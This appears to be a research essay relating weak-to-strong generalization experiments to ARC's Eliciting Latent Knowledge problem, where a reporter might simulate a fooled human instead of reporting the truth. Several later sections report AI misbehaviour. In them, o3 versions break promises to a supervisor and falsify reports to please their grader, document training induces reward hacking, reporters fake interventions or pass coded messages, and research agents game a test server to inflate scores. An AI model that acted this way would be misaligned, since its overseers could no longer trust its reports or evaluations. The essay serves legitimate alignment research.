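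PGR also rose with the gap between supervisor and student, as it had on OpenAI's language benchmarks. If the ceiling is what each student achieves with its own reinforcement learning, direct transfer recovered about 55% of the performance gap for the 1.5B student, 64% for the 3B and 80% for the 14B. This is partly because the larger models could already solve many of the problems before this training.

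The second step of the chain recovered a smaller share of the gap than the first. In the first step, the 1.5B intermediate recovered 55% of the gap and scored 53.0%, well above the original teacher's 39.8%. In the second, the 3B student recovered only 36% of the remaining gap. It would have scored about 64% if it had recovered 55%.

A more accurate teacher did not always produce a better student either. Bao and colleagues trained a 7B student with a 3B teacher that was partway through reinforcement learning. The teacher scored 66.0%, and the student peaked at 73.8%. A fully trained 1.5B teacher scored only 63.6%, but its 7B student peaked at 77.5%. This is a problem for any strategy that assumes students will improve whenever their teacher becomes more accurate.

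Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may narrow what the next model can inherit from the original expert, much as intermediate models can filter out the truth in the linear theory. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that students were more often right on questions where only their own knowledge gave the correct answer than on questions where only the supervisor's did. This also suggests that knowledge only the first supervisor has could gradually be lost along a chain of models.

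Copying a weak teacher's written solutions was far more damaging. When Bao and colleagues first fine-tuned students on solutions by the 0.5B teacher, every student fell to about the teacher's level, and the 14B student lost 32 percentage points. Even after further training on its own solutions, the 14B student's best score was 19.4 points below what it reached without the copying phase. The form of supervision therefore matters as well as the size of the steps.

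### How well the prediction holds

The five sets of experiments broadly support the expectation that chains help where small steps generalize better than large ones:

| Task | PGR of a single step as the gap widens | Chain compared with a single step |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, GPT-4 family | Falls | Better, especially for large students |
| Language benchmarks | Rises | Slightly better |
| Reward modeling | Roughly constant | No better |
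| Chess, Qwen3 | No steady trend | Slightly better |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 | Rises | Slightly worse |

Other tasks seem to favor small steps too. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR in image classification fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7B model improved more when supervised by another 7B model than by a 1.5B one. Both results meet the condition for bootstrapping, but neither shows that a chain of intermediate models would work.

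Two earlier studies used one intermediate model to limit the harm that weak supervision does to the student. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), the intermediate model helped the final student, Mistral-7B, generalize better and reduced deception, meaning good behavior on cases the supervisor understands and bad behavior on those it doesn't. The paper suggests that the intermediate model understood some cases that the weak one didn't, which left fewer in which the student could deceive it. ARC's AI assistance is meant to have the same effect. Mistral-7B still showed some deception, as one would expect if there were cases that the intermediate model didn't understand either. When Somerstep and colleagues put GPT-3.5 Turbo between a weak supervisor and GPT-4o mini, the student lost less accuracy but still lost some.

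A chain of overseers has similar limits. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modeled a process in which each model that passes oversight oversees the next one, and found that success rates fall as the overseen systems get stronger.

These comparisons mostly measure overall accuracy, so there is less evidence on whether particular errors pass through a chain. Researchers could test this directly with the synthetic labels from OpenAI's experiments. They could start with correct labels and flip some on the longest prompts, where students quickly learn the errors, and an equal number at random. They would then train a chain of three students, with new prompts at every step, and measure accuracy separately on long and short prompts.

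The random errors should mostly disappear after the first step. If the counterexample applies, the errors on long prompts should persist through all three steps, even as accuracy on the other prompts improves. The researchers would also train the largest student directly on the original labels to test whether the intermediate models affect these errors. If this student repeated more of the errors than the last student in the chain, the intermediate models would have filtered some out.

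## Generative fine-tuning and priors that favor direct translation

Generative fine-tuning changes the student before it sees any weak labels, whereas bootstrapping changes which model labels the data. The student first trains to predict text related to the task, as in pretraining, and the weak labels and the loss stay the same. Burns and colleagues hoped this would make the task more salient to the student, so that the weak labels could elicit the right concept more easily. They cite earlier work in which a language model trained only to predict the text of online reviews came to represent sentiment clearly.

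### Responses without the ratings

The researchers tested generative fine-tuning on reward modeling, where naive fine-tuning had usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Each item in OpenAI's ChatGPT data contains a request or conversation, at least two responses, and human preferences between them. The researchers ignored the preferences and trained the student to predict all the responses, including those raters had ranked worst. They then trained the student on the weak labels as usual.

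The extra training also helps models that learn from correct labels, so Burns and colleagues gave it to the ceiling model too, which makes the test stricter. For example, if the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student reaches 63%, and the extra training raises the ceiling from 70% to 72%, then PGR is 30% against the old ceiling and 25% against the new one.

Even with the adjusted ceiling, generative fine-tuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Combining it with early stopping on true labels brought PGR to about 30–40%, close to the results on the other tasks. This combination requires the correct answers, but it shows that the gains from the two methods add together.

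Burns and colleagues warn that some of the gain may come from leakage. The responses aren't labeled with raters' preferences, but some came from humans or stronger models. If most of them are good, a student trained to predict them may assign higher likelihood to good responses than to bad ones. It could then choose the better response partly by its likelihood, even if the weak labels had elicited nothing. Adjusting the ceiling doesn't fully correct for this, because a model trained on correct labels benefits less from the leak.

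A simple check would be to rank the responses by likelihood before the student sees any weak labels, and count how often the ranking matches the raters' preferences. Burns and colleagues suggested collecting responses only from weaker models, but left this to future work. They showed that weak-to-strong gains are possible without human answers in the pretraining data. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise vision models that had learned from unlabeled images, and the students became significantly more accurate than AlexNet. That experiment didn't involve generative fine-tuning, so the leakage question remains open for reward modeling.

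### What the probes measured

Burns and colleagues did not measure how salient the task was to their generatively fine-tuned students. The closest evidence comes from a separate experiment on some of the language benchmarks, in which they trained linear probes on the strong model's final activations:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model, with correct labels | 72% |
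| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on the weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the first and last results, so even labels with many errors had made the correct answers easier to read from the model. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than a student fine-tuned on the weak labels alone, so the student's activations contained correct information that its answers didn't reflect. Burns and colleagues compare this to an earlier finding that models trained on biased labels can give very biased answers and still represent the intended concept well.

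*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that weak-to-strong training can bring out a feature the strong model acquired in pretraining while preserving its features for other tasks. Several earlier theories, including the one based on misfit, treat the strong model's features as fixed, so they can't explain why a probe would work better after fine-tuning on weak labels.

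The probe experiment gives only partial evidence about salience, because Burns and colleagues report no probe trained to predict the supervisor's verdicts. Weak fine-tuning may have made those verdicts easier to read, as well as the truth. If both became easier to read by the same amount, the change would not make the student more likely to favor the truth. The probes also used only the final activations, so fine-tuning may have moved information there from earlier layers without making it any clearer.

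Burns and colleagues suggest using this effect in two stages, first fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear and then eliciting it with a simple probe. But a developer with only weak labels would have to train the probe on those, and the probe could learn the supervisor's judgment instead of the concept. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar concern about interpretability research. A single neuron that seems to show whether a diamond is in the room might instead show whether a human thinks so.

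### A cheaper translator

ARC's regularizers are meant to penalize simulation more than translation. Generative fine-tuning is also meant to favor translation, but by making it easier, without directly penalizing simulation.

The method can still affect which reporter training selects. Paul Christiano's earlier post *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* treats gradient descent as though it penalized the squared distance between a model's weights and their starting values. On this view, training always favors reporters whose weights are close to the starting weights. Generative fine-tuning changes the starting weights, and it helps if the new ones are closer to the translator, relative to the simulator, than the old ones were.

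This gets only the lowest grade of match, "same intuition", so the builder-breaker game has to start again. The builder proposes text that makes translation easy. The breaker would naturally reply that the same text could make simulation easy too, and ARC's appendix on weight sharing gives the argument for this.

### Reusing the predictor's model of people

A reporter that shares the predictor's weights could reuse the predictor's model of people, so it would need little extra to simulate them. Christiano roughly estimates the saving in an earlier post.

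Suppose the model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify. The simulator might need 1,000 more, because it only has to point to the part that predicts what people will write in the training set. The translator might need 10,000 more, for rules that connect the model's concepts to ordinary language. A preference for simplicity would then select the simulator, even though their total lengths differ by less than a millionth of a percent.

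Christiano's proposed remedy was to make the translator "pay for itself". A model with a translator describes language twice, in the translation rules and in its model of the people who speak it. He wanted training to learn the translation rules first and then use them to narrow down the possible models of people:

1. Training specifies half of the world model and two outputs, one that translates and one that predicts human answers. The outputs cost 11,000 bits together.
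2. It fills in the rest of the world model, including how people answer questions, but accepts only versions in which the two outputs agree on a carefully checked set of questions.
3. If one in 2^10,000 possible models of people would use language correctly, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits. The total is a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for the simulator alone.

At best, this removes the simulator's advantage. To favor the translator, Christiano added training cases in which a more thorough labeling process catches the ordinary labelers' mistakes. A simulator would then have to predict the thorough process, which might take 2,000 bits. He called the assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic" and described the whole post as work in progress. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the ideas with him, wrote a follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which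 identifies many problems with the proposal and patches for some of them.

Generative fine-tuning reverses the order Christiano wanted, because the student learns a great deal about what people say before it learns to report anything, and the extra text teaches it more. It also conflicts with ARC's practical advice. Christiano and colleagues would like to train some reporters on data the predictor has never seen, so that it can't reliably infer what the human evaluators are able to notice.

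### Why ARC set the shortcut aside

ARC nevertheless doesn't treat weight sharing as the central case, because blocking the shortcut would still leave reporters that build their own model of people. Stopping those reporters would take something other than simplicity, and Christiano and colleagues expect the two kinds of simulator to behave similarly in most other ways. They conclude that the simulator without the shortcut is probably the harder problem. As a counterexample, it also needs fewer assumptions and applies even to predictors in domains that have nothing to do with people.

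They also considered whether the predictor's knowledge of people could help the honest reporter. They are quite skeptical, because they expect the simulator to exploit that knowledge just as well.

These are good reasons for someone seeking a strategy that works in the worst case, but they matter less for predicting which reporter a particular model will learn in an experiment. Language models start with extensive knowledge of people, so the shortcut is the more likely route for them.

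### Text that reveals the judge

If the breaker is right, the effect of generative fine-tuning depends on what the text reveals about the supervisor. The following squared distances from the starting weights are made up to show how this could work:

| Text the student trains on first | Distance to translator | Distance to simulator | Closer reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | Simulator |
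| Text about the task | 6 | 8 | Translator |
| The same text plus the supervisor's reasons for its verdicts | 5 | 3 | Simulator |

The last row has the shortest distance to the translator, and a probe for the truth might work best there. Training would still favor the simulator, because the text helped the simulator more. The gain from generative fine-tuning should therefore shrink as the text reveals more about how the supervisor judges, and become a loss if simulation becomes easy enough. Any loss should appear on the questions the supervisor gets wrong. An extreme case is the experiment that put the weak label in the prompt, which made simulation nearly trivial and brought PGR close to zero.

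For the SmartVault, suitable text might be reports on past episodes. These would teach the model words for diamonds, robbers and cameras, which a translator needs. But people who had watched faked footage would have written that the diamond was safe, so the reports would also teach the model what people write when they are fooled.

OpenAI's positive result doesn't count against this prediction, because the supervisor in that experiment was a small language model, and the ChatGPT responses probably revealed little about that model's mistakes. The correct labels were human preferences, so a perfect simulator of the human raters would have had perfect accuracy. Text that made human judgment more salient would therefore have raised PGR on this task, but it could lower PGR where humans are the fallible supervisors.

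The same ambiguity appears in Wen and colleagues' task, where the judges have a hidden preference for poems that mention the sun. Predicting more poems would not reveal this preference, but reading the judges' explanations would do so immediately. That would be a success if the goal was to learn the judges' taste, but a failure if it was to learn which poems are good.

### Models that read about their graders

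Researchers have trained models on text about how graders judge, though not as a first step in weak-to-strong training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this to measure how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training and trained two copies of each, by ordinary next-word prediction, on thousands of synthetic documents such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these two preferences.

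In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

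A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. In experiments on coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence relative to other authorities grew during the run. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law, the effect changed comparatively little during the run, so late versions weren't simply more responsive to anything they read.

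These results support one step of the breaker's argument. Predicting text is enough to teach a model what its judge wants, and the model can act on this later when no prompt mentions it. The results also show that such text may have little effect on a model with no habit of pleasing graders. OpenAI's weak-to-strong students were base models, so they had no such habit from reinforcement learning. But training on weak labels would reward them for predicting the supervisor, and rewarding the wrong thing seems to strengthen the effect. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests, its average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

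The early version of o3 broke its promise less often than before under *both* sets of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty and promise-keeping more salient, regardless of what the documents said about the grader. If so, text can make a subject more salient without conveying the intended lesson about it.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found something similar in Anthropic's models. One set of training documents described Claude as prone to exploiting flaws in its rewards, and another said that it never did so. Neither set included examples of the behavior. The largest model in their main series reasoned about how to get reward in 0.5% of responses before this training, 7.3% after training on the first set, and 2.2% after training on the second. Some documents in the second set said that following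 the user's intent was the best way to maximize reward.

Another of their experiments follows the same order as generative fine-tuning, with text first and a faulty training signal afterwards. Models were trained on the documents and then given ordinary supervised training, after which they showed very little reward-seeking. The researchers then placed them in a simple environment that encouraged exploits. All the models began to exploit their rewards more, but those trained on documents about Claude exploiting rewards became substantially more reward-seeking. The documents had apparently changed how the models responded to later training, even though their behavior had looked normal before it. Most of the effects weakened considerably in more realistic training.

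Both studies measured behavior, not what a student would report as true, and the o3 evidence comes from a single training run. Newer models may not need such documents. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's evidence that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, represents its grader internally, and that steering the model against this representation changes its behavior and lowers its reward in training. A simulator built on such a model could use that representation and would have much less to learn.

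### Comparisons still to run

A direct test needs questions with answers that don't depend on anyone's preferences, and a supervisor that makes predictable mistakes. The supervisor could be a small model or a group of people who share some misconceptions. Students would train on equal amounts of text before seeing the same weak labels:

| Text before the weak labels | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Task text by strong writers | PGR rises, as it did for OpenAI |
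| Task text by writers no better than the supervisor | PGR rises less if the original gain came from leakage |
| Weak writers' text plus the supervisor's explanations of its verdicts | The student repeats more of the supervisor's errors |
| Weak writers' text plus explanations by an equally accurate judge with different errors | The student repeats fewer of the supervisor's errors than in the previous row |

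The last comparison controls for the useful information about the task that explanations also contain. Explanations from two equally accurate judges should contain similar amounts of it, so any extra copying would come from knowing how this supervisor judges. Each condition would also need its own ceiling model, especially since Hu and colleagues found that training on their synthetic documents made models somewhat less capable.

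Researchers appear to have run only the first of these comparisons. A null result would be easy to misread because, in early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that models could state what they had learned from the documents when asked, but often failed to use it on tasks. Researchers should therefore first check that the explanations help the student predict the supervisor's verdicts, and that a probe can read those verdicts more easily than before.

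They should also vary the size of the student. Larger students copied fewer errors in OpenAI's experiments, perhaps because they had learned little about how their supervisors made errors. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the documents about exploiting rewards increased reward-seeking reasoning more in larger models. If large students are also better at using explanations of a supervisor's verdicts, they could copy more of its errors than small students do.

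## Strategies and methods without a counterpart

Four of the strategies proposed for ELK have no close counterpart among the methods Burns and colleagues tested, mainly because ELK's predictor also forecasts the footage, while a weak-to-strong student only answers questions. To test any of these strategies, researchers would need a student that also predicts something else, as the model in the Python vault predicts its three measurements.

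Some weak-to-strong methods have no counterpart among ARC's strategies either. They try to clean up the labels, which ARC mostly assumes are clean already.

### Reporters that work with too many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that decides whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. This test would produce gibberish with a predictor whose nodes were arranged differently. The human simulator uses only the footage, so it would still give sensible answers with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. ARC therefore considered penalizing reporters that work with many predictors.

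Nobody can count all the possible predictors, so ARC's pseudocode measures how much simpler a predictor could be and still suit the reporter. It starts from the real predictor and searches for the simplest one with which the reporter's answers still look plausible to a person. Then

penalty = complexity of the real predictor − complexity of the simplest suitable predictor + complexity of the reporter

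The breaker's reply is a reporter that stores a description of the predictor it expects. If it finds that predictor, it simulates a human, and otherwise it talks nonsense. It works with only one predictor, so the first two terms cancel out and it pays only for its own complexity. The figures below are made up to show when this succeeds:

| Reporter | Penalty if the predictor's complexity is 1,000 | Penalty if it is 100 |
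|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 − 700 + 200 = 500 | 100 − 90 + 200 = 210 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 − 100 + 50 = 950 | 100 − 20 + 50 = 130 |
| Human simulator that checks the predictor | 1,000 − 1,000 + 1,050 = 1,050 | 100 − 100 + 150 = 150 |

The penalty favors the translator over both simulators when the predictor is complex, because a description of the predictor takes up a lot of space, but it favors the simulators when the predictor is simple. Even an enormous predictor can be simple to describe, for example if it models physics by applying the same few laws to every atom. Christiano and colleagues see significant promise in the penalty when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they think is typical.

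Two entrants in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 contest proposed penalizing reporters that are easy to adapt to other predictors. ARC replied that a simulator's workings could be scrambled so that adapting it would be as hard as building a new one.

For a weak-to-strong version, researchers could train several predictors of the vault's measurements from different random starting points, which should produce similar forecasts but different internal states. They would then train a reporter on one predictor using weak labels and attach it to the others. A supervisor simulator should still agree with the supervisor, while a translator should fail. The reporter would have to receive the forecasts in a fixed format, because a simulator that read them from the internal state would also fail on the other predictors.

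### Better models without the human's concepts

Imitative generalization is the most speculative of ARC's strategies for improving the training data. With AI-assisted labeling, people might fall behind the predictor because gradient descent can learn some things more cheaply than science can. Imitative generalization would apply a similar search to people's own model of the world:

1. Developers define a space of possible changes to the human's Bayes net.
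2. They train a model to forecast what a person with AI assistants would predict after adopting any given change.
3. They search for the change that leads to the best predictions.

Someone who adopted this change would then operate the SmartVault and label the results. A reporter that simulated a less informed person would get some of these labels wrong.

The counterexample is ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts a model uses to describe the world. The net that predicts best may have no nodes for diamonds or robbers, although ARC hopes that the search would add an understanding of transistors and leave those concepts unchanged. A person using that net could forecast the footage very well without being able to say where the diamond is.

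Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code that simulates our universe. We might eventually find the diamond in the code, and the right correspondence might be obvious once we saw it. But ARC wants a procedure for recognizing the right correspondence in any net, and a naive search could find the human simulator again. ARC calls this problem ontology identification and can't tell whether it is 5% or 50% of ELK's remaining difficulty.

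In a weak-to-strong experiment, the strong model could supply notes that help the supervisor predict the vault's measurements. Researchers can check those predictions without knowing where the diamond is. The supervisor would then use the notes to label the diamond's location, and the student would train on these labels. The notes could be in plain English, or they could be strings of numbers optimized only to improve the supervisor's predictions. If ARC is right, the numbers could improve the predictions more than the English notes do but help less with the labels.

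### Answers that help another system

The contest proposal that rewards answers for being useful to a second AI doesn't specify what that AI uses them for. The second AI might guess the predictor's activations, predict future observations, tamper with sensors, or defend them. The proposal is most plausible when the second AI has limited computing power, because it then can't interpret answers that use the predictor's state as a random seed.

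A reporter has an incentive to use a code because true answers can carry less information than a code could. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry up to 20 bits, but if the true answer to each question is "yes" 90% of the time, honest answers carry at most about 9.4 bits. An arbitrary code could carry about twice as much, provided nobody can check the answers.

Critic training, in which a strong student is trained by reinforcement learning to write critiques that help its weak teacher, is fairly close to this proposal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned it and three other methods from earlier work by hand. None of the four had a PGR above 0.23 on a test of which chat responses people prefer.

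Critic training differs from the proposal because the system that uses the answers is also the judge. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding answers that help a human predict future video, and found a simpler counterexample, in which a thief has taken the diamond and left a convincing image in front of the camera. A person told that the diamond is gone would wrongly expect to see an empty pedestal, while a person told that it is safe would correctly expect to see a diamond. The human simulator's false answer, that the diamond is safe, is therefore more useful for predicting the video than the true answer.

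A closer test would use a small third model that supplies no labels. This model would read the student's yes-or-no answers about the vault and try to predict the results of an audit that the supervisor never sees. Some questions would concern facts unrelated to the audit. If the student's accuracy on those questions fell as the third model's predictions improved, the student would probably be using its answers to them to pass coded information to the third model.

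### Changing the predictor's state

Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal to test reporters by intervening on the predictor:

1. A person chooses a question and a different answer to it, such as "What if the diamond had left the pedestal at noon?"
2. An algorithm finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer.
3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on what changed.
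4. The reporter answers further questions, and a person judges whether the answers are plausible.

With a direct translator, the smallest change should remove the diamond at noon, and the new footage will show an empty pedestal all afternoon. A human simulator bases its answers only on the footage, so the smallest change might erase the diamond from just the noon frames. The diamond itself is unchanged, so it reappears in later frames and the simulator's answers stop making sense.

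This works best if each answer depends on a fixed, small part of the predictor. But a predictor might store its inferences as a list of sentences, in whatever order it made them. We then couldn't know in advance which part of the list would describe the diamond, so a clean intervention would be difficult.

A reporter could also fake the intervention. It would monitor one small part of the predictor's state and simulate a human as long as that part looked normal. Otherwise, it would treat the change as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond left at noon", and simulate a human who had been told this. Encoding the message takes only a tiny change, so the algorithm would select it as the smallest intervention. The reporter's later answers would pass every check.

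Mallen and colleagues came close to part of this when they altered activations in their quirky models along the directions their probes had found. But they used these interventions to examine finished probes, whereas Demski's proposal would use them in training. Researchers could try the full proposal on the Python vault by changing the model's state until the reporter reports that the diamond left at a certain line. They would then rerun the later layers and compare the predicted measurements with those for a program that really removes the diamond at that line. If the same few activations changed in every test, they should suspect a fake, although a reporter could also spread its message over many activations.

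### Filtering by confidence

ARC's regularizers and methods for cleaning labels serve different purposes. If every label were correct, the regularizers would still be needed, because the translator and the simulator would fit the data equally well, but a label-cleaning method would have nothing to correct. When labels contain errors, cleaning them can reduce the simulator's advantage in fitting the labels, but it adds no penalty for simulation.

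The simplest method without a counterpart is to keep only the supervisor's most confident labels. This helped OpenAI's students only when the labels were very inaccurate. The supervisors' confidence was usually a good guide to their accuracy, so the filter probably removed errors. In the worked example, where 30% of the labels were wrong, the simulator's loss was 1.38 nats lower than the confident translator's. If filtering left only 5% of labels wrong, the difference would be 0.23 nats.

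If filtering left no wrong labels, it would amount to ARC's first strategy, and the SmartVault counterexample would apply in full. Even perfect filtering would therefore leave weak-to-strong training with the problem ARC starts from.

Filtering also throws away information, since the questions a supervisor is sure about are often the easy ones. In separate experiments, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct labels for easy questions only. On the hardest chess puzzles, these models did no better than they had without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language benchmarks, including harder questions usually raised accuracy, even with the same number of examples. Losing the hard questions may explain why filtering stopped helping as the labels improved. When 40% of the labels are wrong, cleaner data can make up for that loss, but when fewer are wrong, filtering improves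 the data less.

### Several supervisors

Combining supervisors helps if they make different mistakes. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) aims to exploit these differences. Its baseline takes a weighted average of the student's losses on the supervisors' labels. *Co-Supervised Learning* instead uses specialized supervisors and tries to find the most suitable one for each example. The gains can be modest. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), replacing one weak supervisor with an ensemble improved a 7-billion-parameter student by 2 to 3 percentage points on three question-answering datasets, and by 1 to 2.5 points when the test questions were harder than the training ones.

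Suppose three supervisors are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they instead all make the same mistake on 10% of the questions and err independently on the rest, with each still 70% accurate overall, the majority is right 78.6% of the time, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the shared mistakes. But just over half of the majority's errors are now unanimous, and adding more supervisors who make the same shared mistakes could never raise its accuracy above 90%.

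Li and Cai prove that disagreements between supervisors can't reveal an error they all share. They construct two possible truths and two supervisors, each of which gives the same labels under both truths. Under one truth, training on the first supervisor's labels reduces the average squared error by 3, and training on the second's increases it by 1. Under the other truth, the effects are reversed. Without correct labels, no method is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at telling whether a given supervisor will help. Having some correct labels can make this possible, and the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on the number of supervisors rather than on the size of the student's representation. The proof covers students whose training is linear in the labels.

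A convincing fake in the SmartVault could fool every human supervisor in the same way, and a student that simulated the whole committee would fit the committee's labels perfectly. Combining several reporters wouldn't help much either. The Alignment Research Center rejected a proposal to train many reporters and keep those that agree, because the group may contain no translators. If training favors one kind of human simulator, that kind will also be common in the group, so a rule that rewards agreement will favor it most.

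### Methods found by automated search

The study that included critic training mainly tested whether AI agents could invent better methods. Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and a server returned the PGR of each attempt. Two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of work on the four hand-tuned methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of agent time and at a cost of about $18,000.

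The study describes five of their methods in detail:

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution | Favors labels that agree with a CCS probe, then adjusts the student so that the order of the two responses doesn't affect its choice | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the labels that best fit the student's representations | 0.75 |
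| MDL curriculum | Trains on the supervisor's most confident half, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Makes labels less certain if the student finds them hard to learn | 0.62 |

The CCS method is partly a consistency constraint, so ARC partly anticipated it. The other methods are mostly ways to choose which labels to trust. The MDL curriculum filters by confidence but adds the hard questions back at the end, which avoids the main drawback of filtering.

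The EM posterior treats the supervisor as a noisy channel, meaning a source that sometimes reports the true answer incorrectly. Suppose the student initially gives "yes" a probability of 80%, but the supervisor's label is "no". On questions like this one, the supervisor's label is "no" 40% of the time when the truth is "yes" and 70% of the time when it is "no". By Bayes' rule, the probability of "yes" is (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 70%, so the method favors "yes" despite the label. If the student had started at 20% because it expected people to say "no", the result would be 12.5%. The method has no independent check on whether the student's initial probability reflects the truth or what people believe.

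Overlap density could make simulation easier. It favors labels that a simple classifier can predict from the student's representations and that similar examples share. Random errors meet neither criterion, but a systematic error that the student could easily copy would meet both, as would the false label on a whole group of convincing fakes. The epiplexity method has a similar weakness because it treats labels that the student learns readily as reliable.

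The scores were high partly because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, which in effect turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best result, and others worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction and watching the score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected the cheating and disqualified those entries.

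Performance on new tasks is therefore better evidence. The researchers applied the two best methods to math and coding, tuning the settings but not changing the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, about twice the result of the best hand-tuned method. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on math but made coding worse. It relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code. Like the confidence loss, it needs a student that already tends to answer correctly.

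The researchers also tried the EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by only 0.5 points, within the noise. The model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels, and the researchers suspect a better prompt could have drawn out stronger ones.

Automated search can find methods that transfer better than this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), similar agents worked on ten known alignment failures. For all ten, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that no agent had optimized, and the methods also worked on a much larger model. But the study didn't involve weak labels, so it provides little evidence about the choice between translation and simulation.

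Researchers could test whether the weak-to-strong methods remove only noise by reusing the labels proposed earlier for testing chains of students, in which half of the errors are random and half are on the longest prompts. They would count how many errors of each kind remain after cleaning. Overlap density should remove most of the random errors but keep many of the errors on long prompts, and a student trained on the remaining labels should copy those long-prompt errors.
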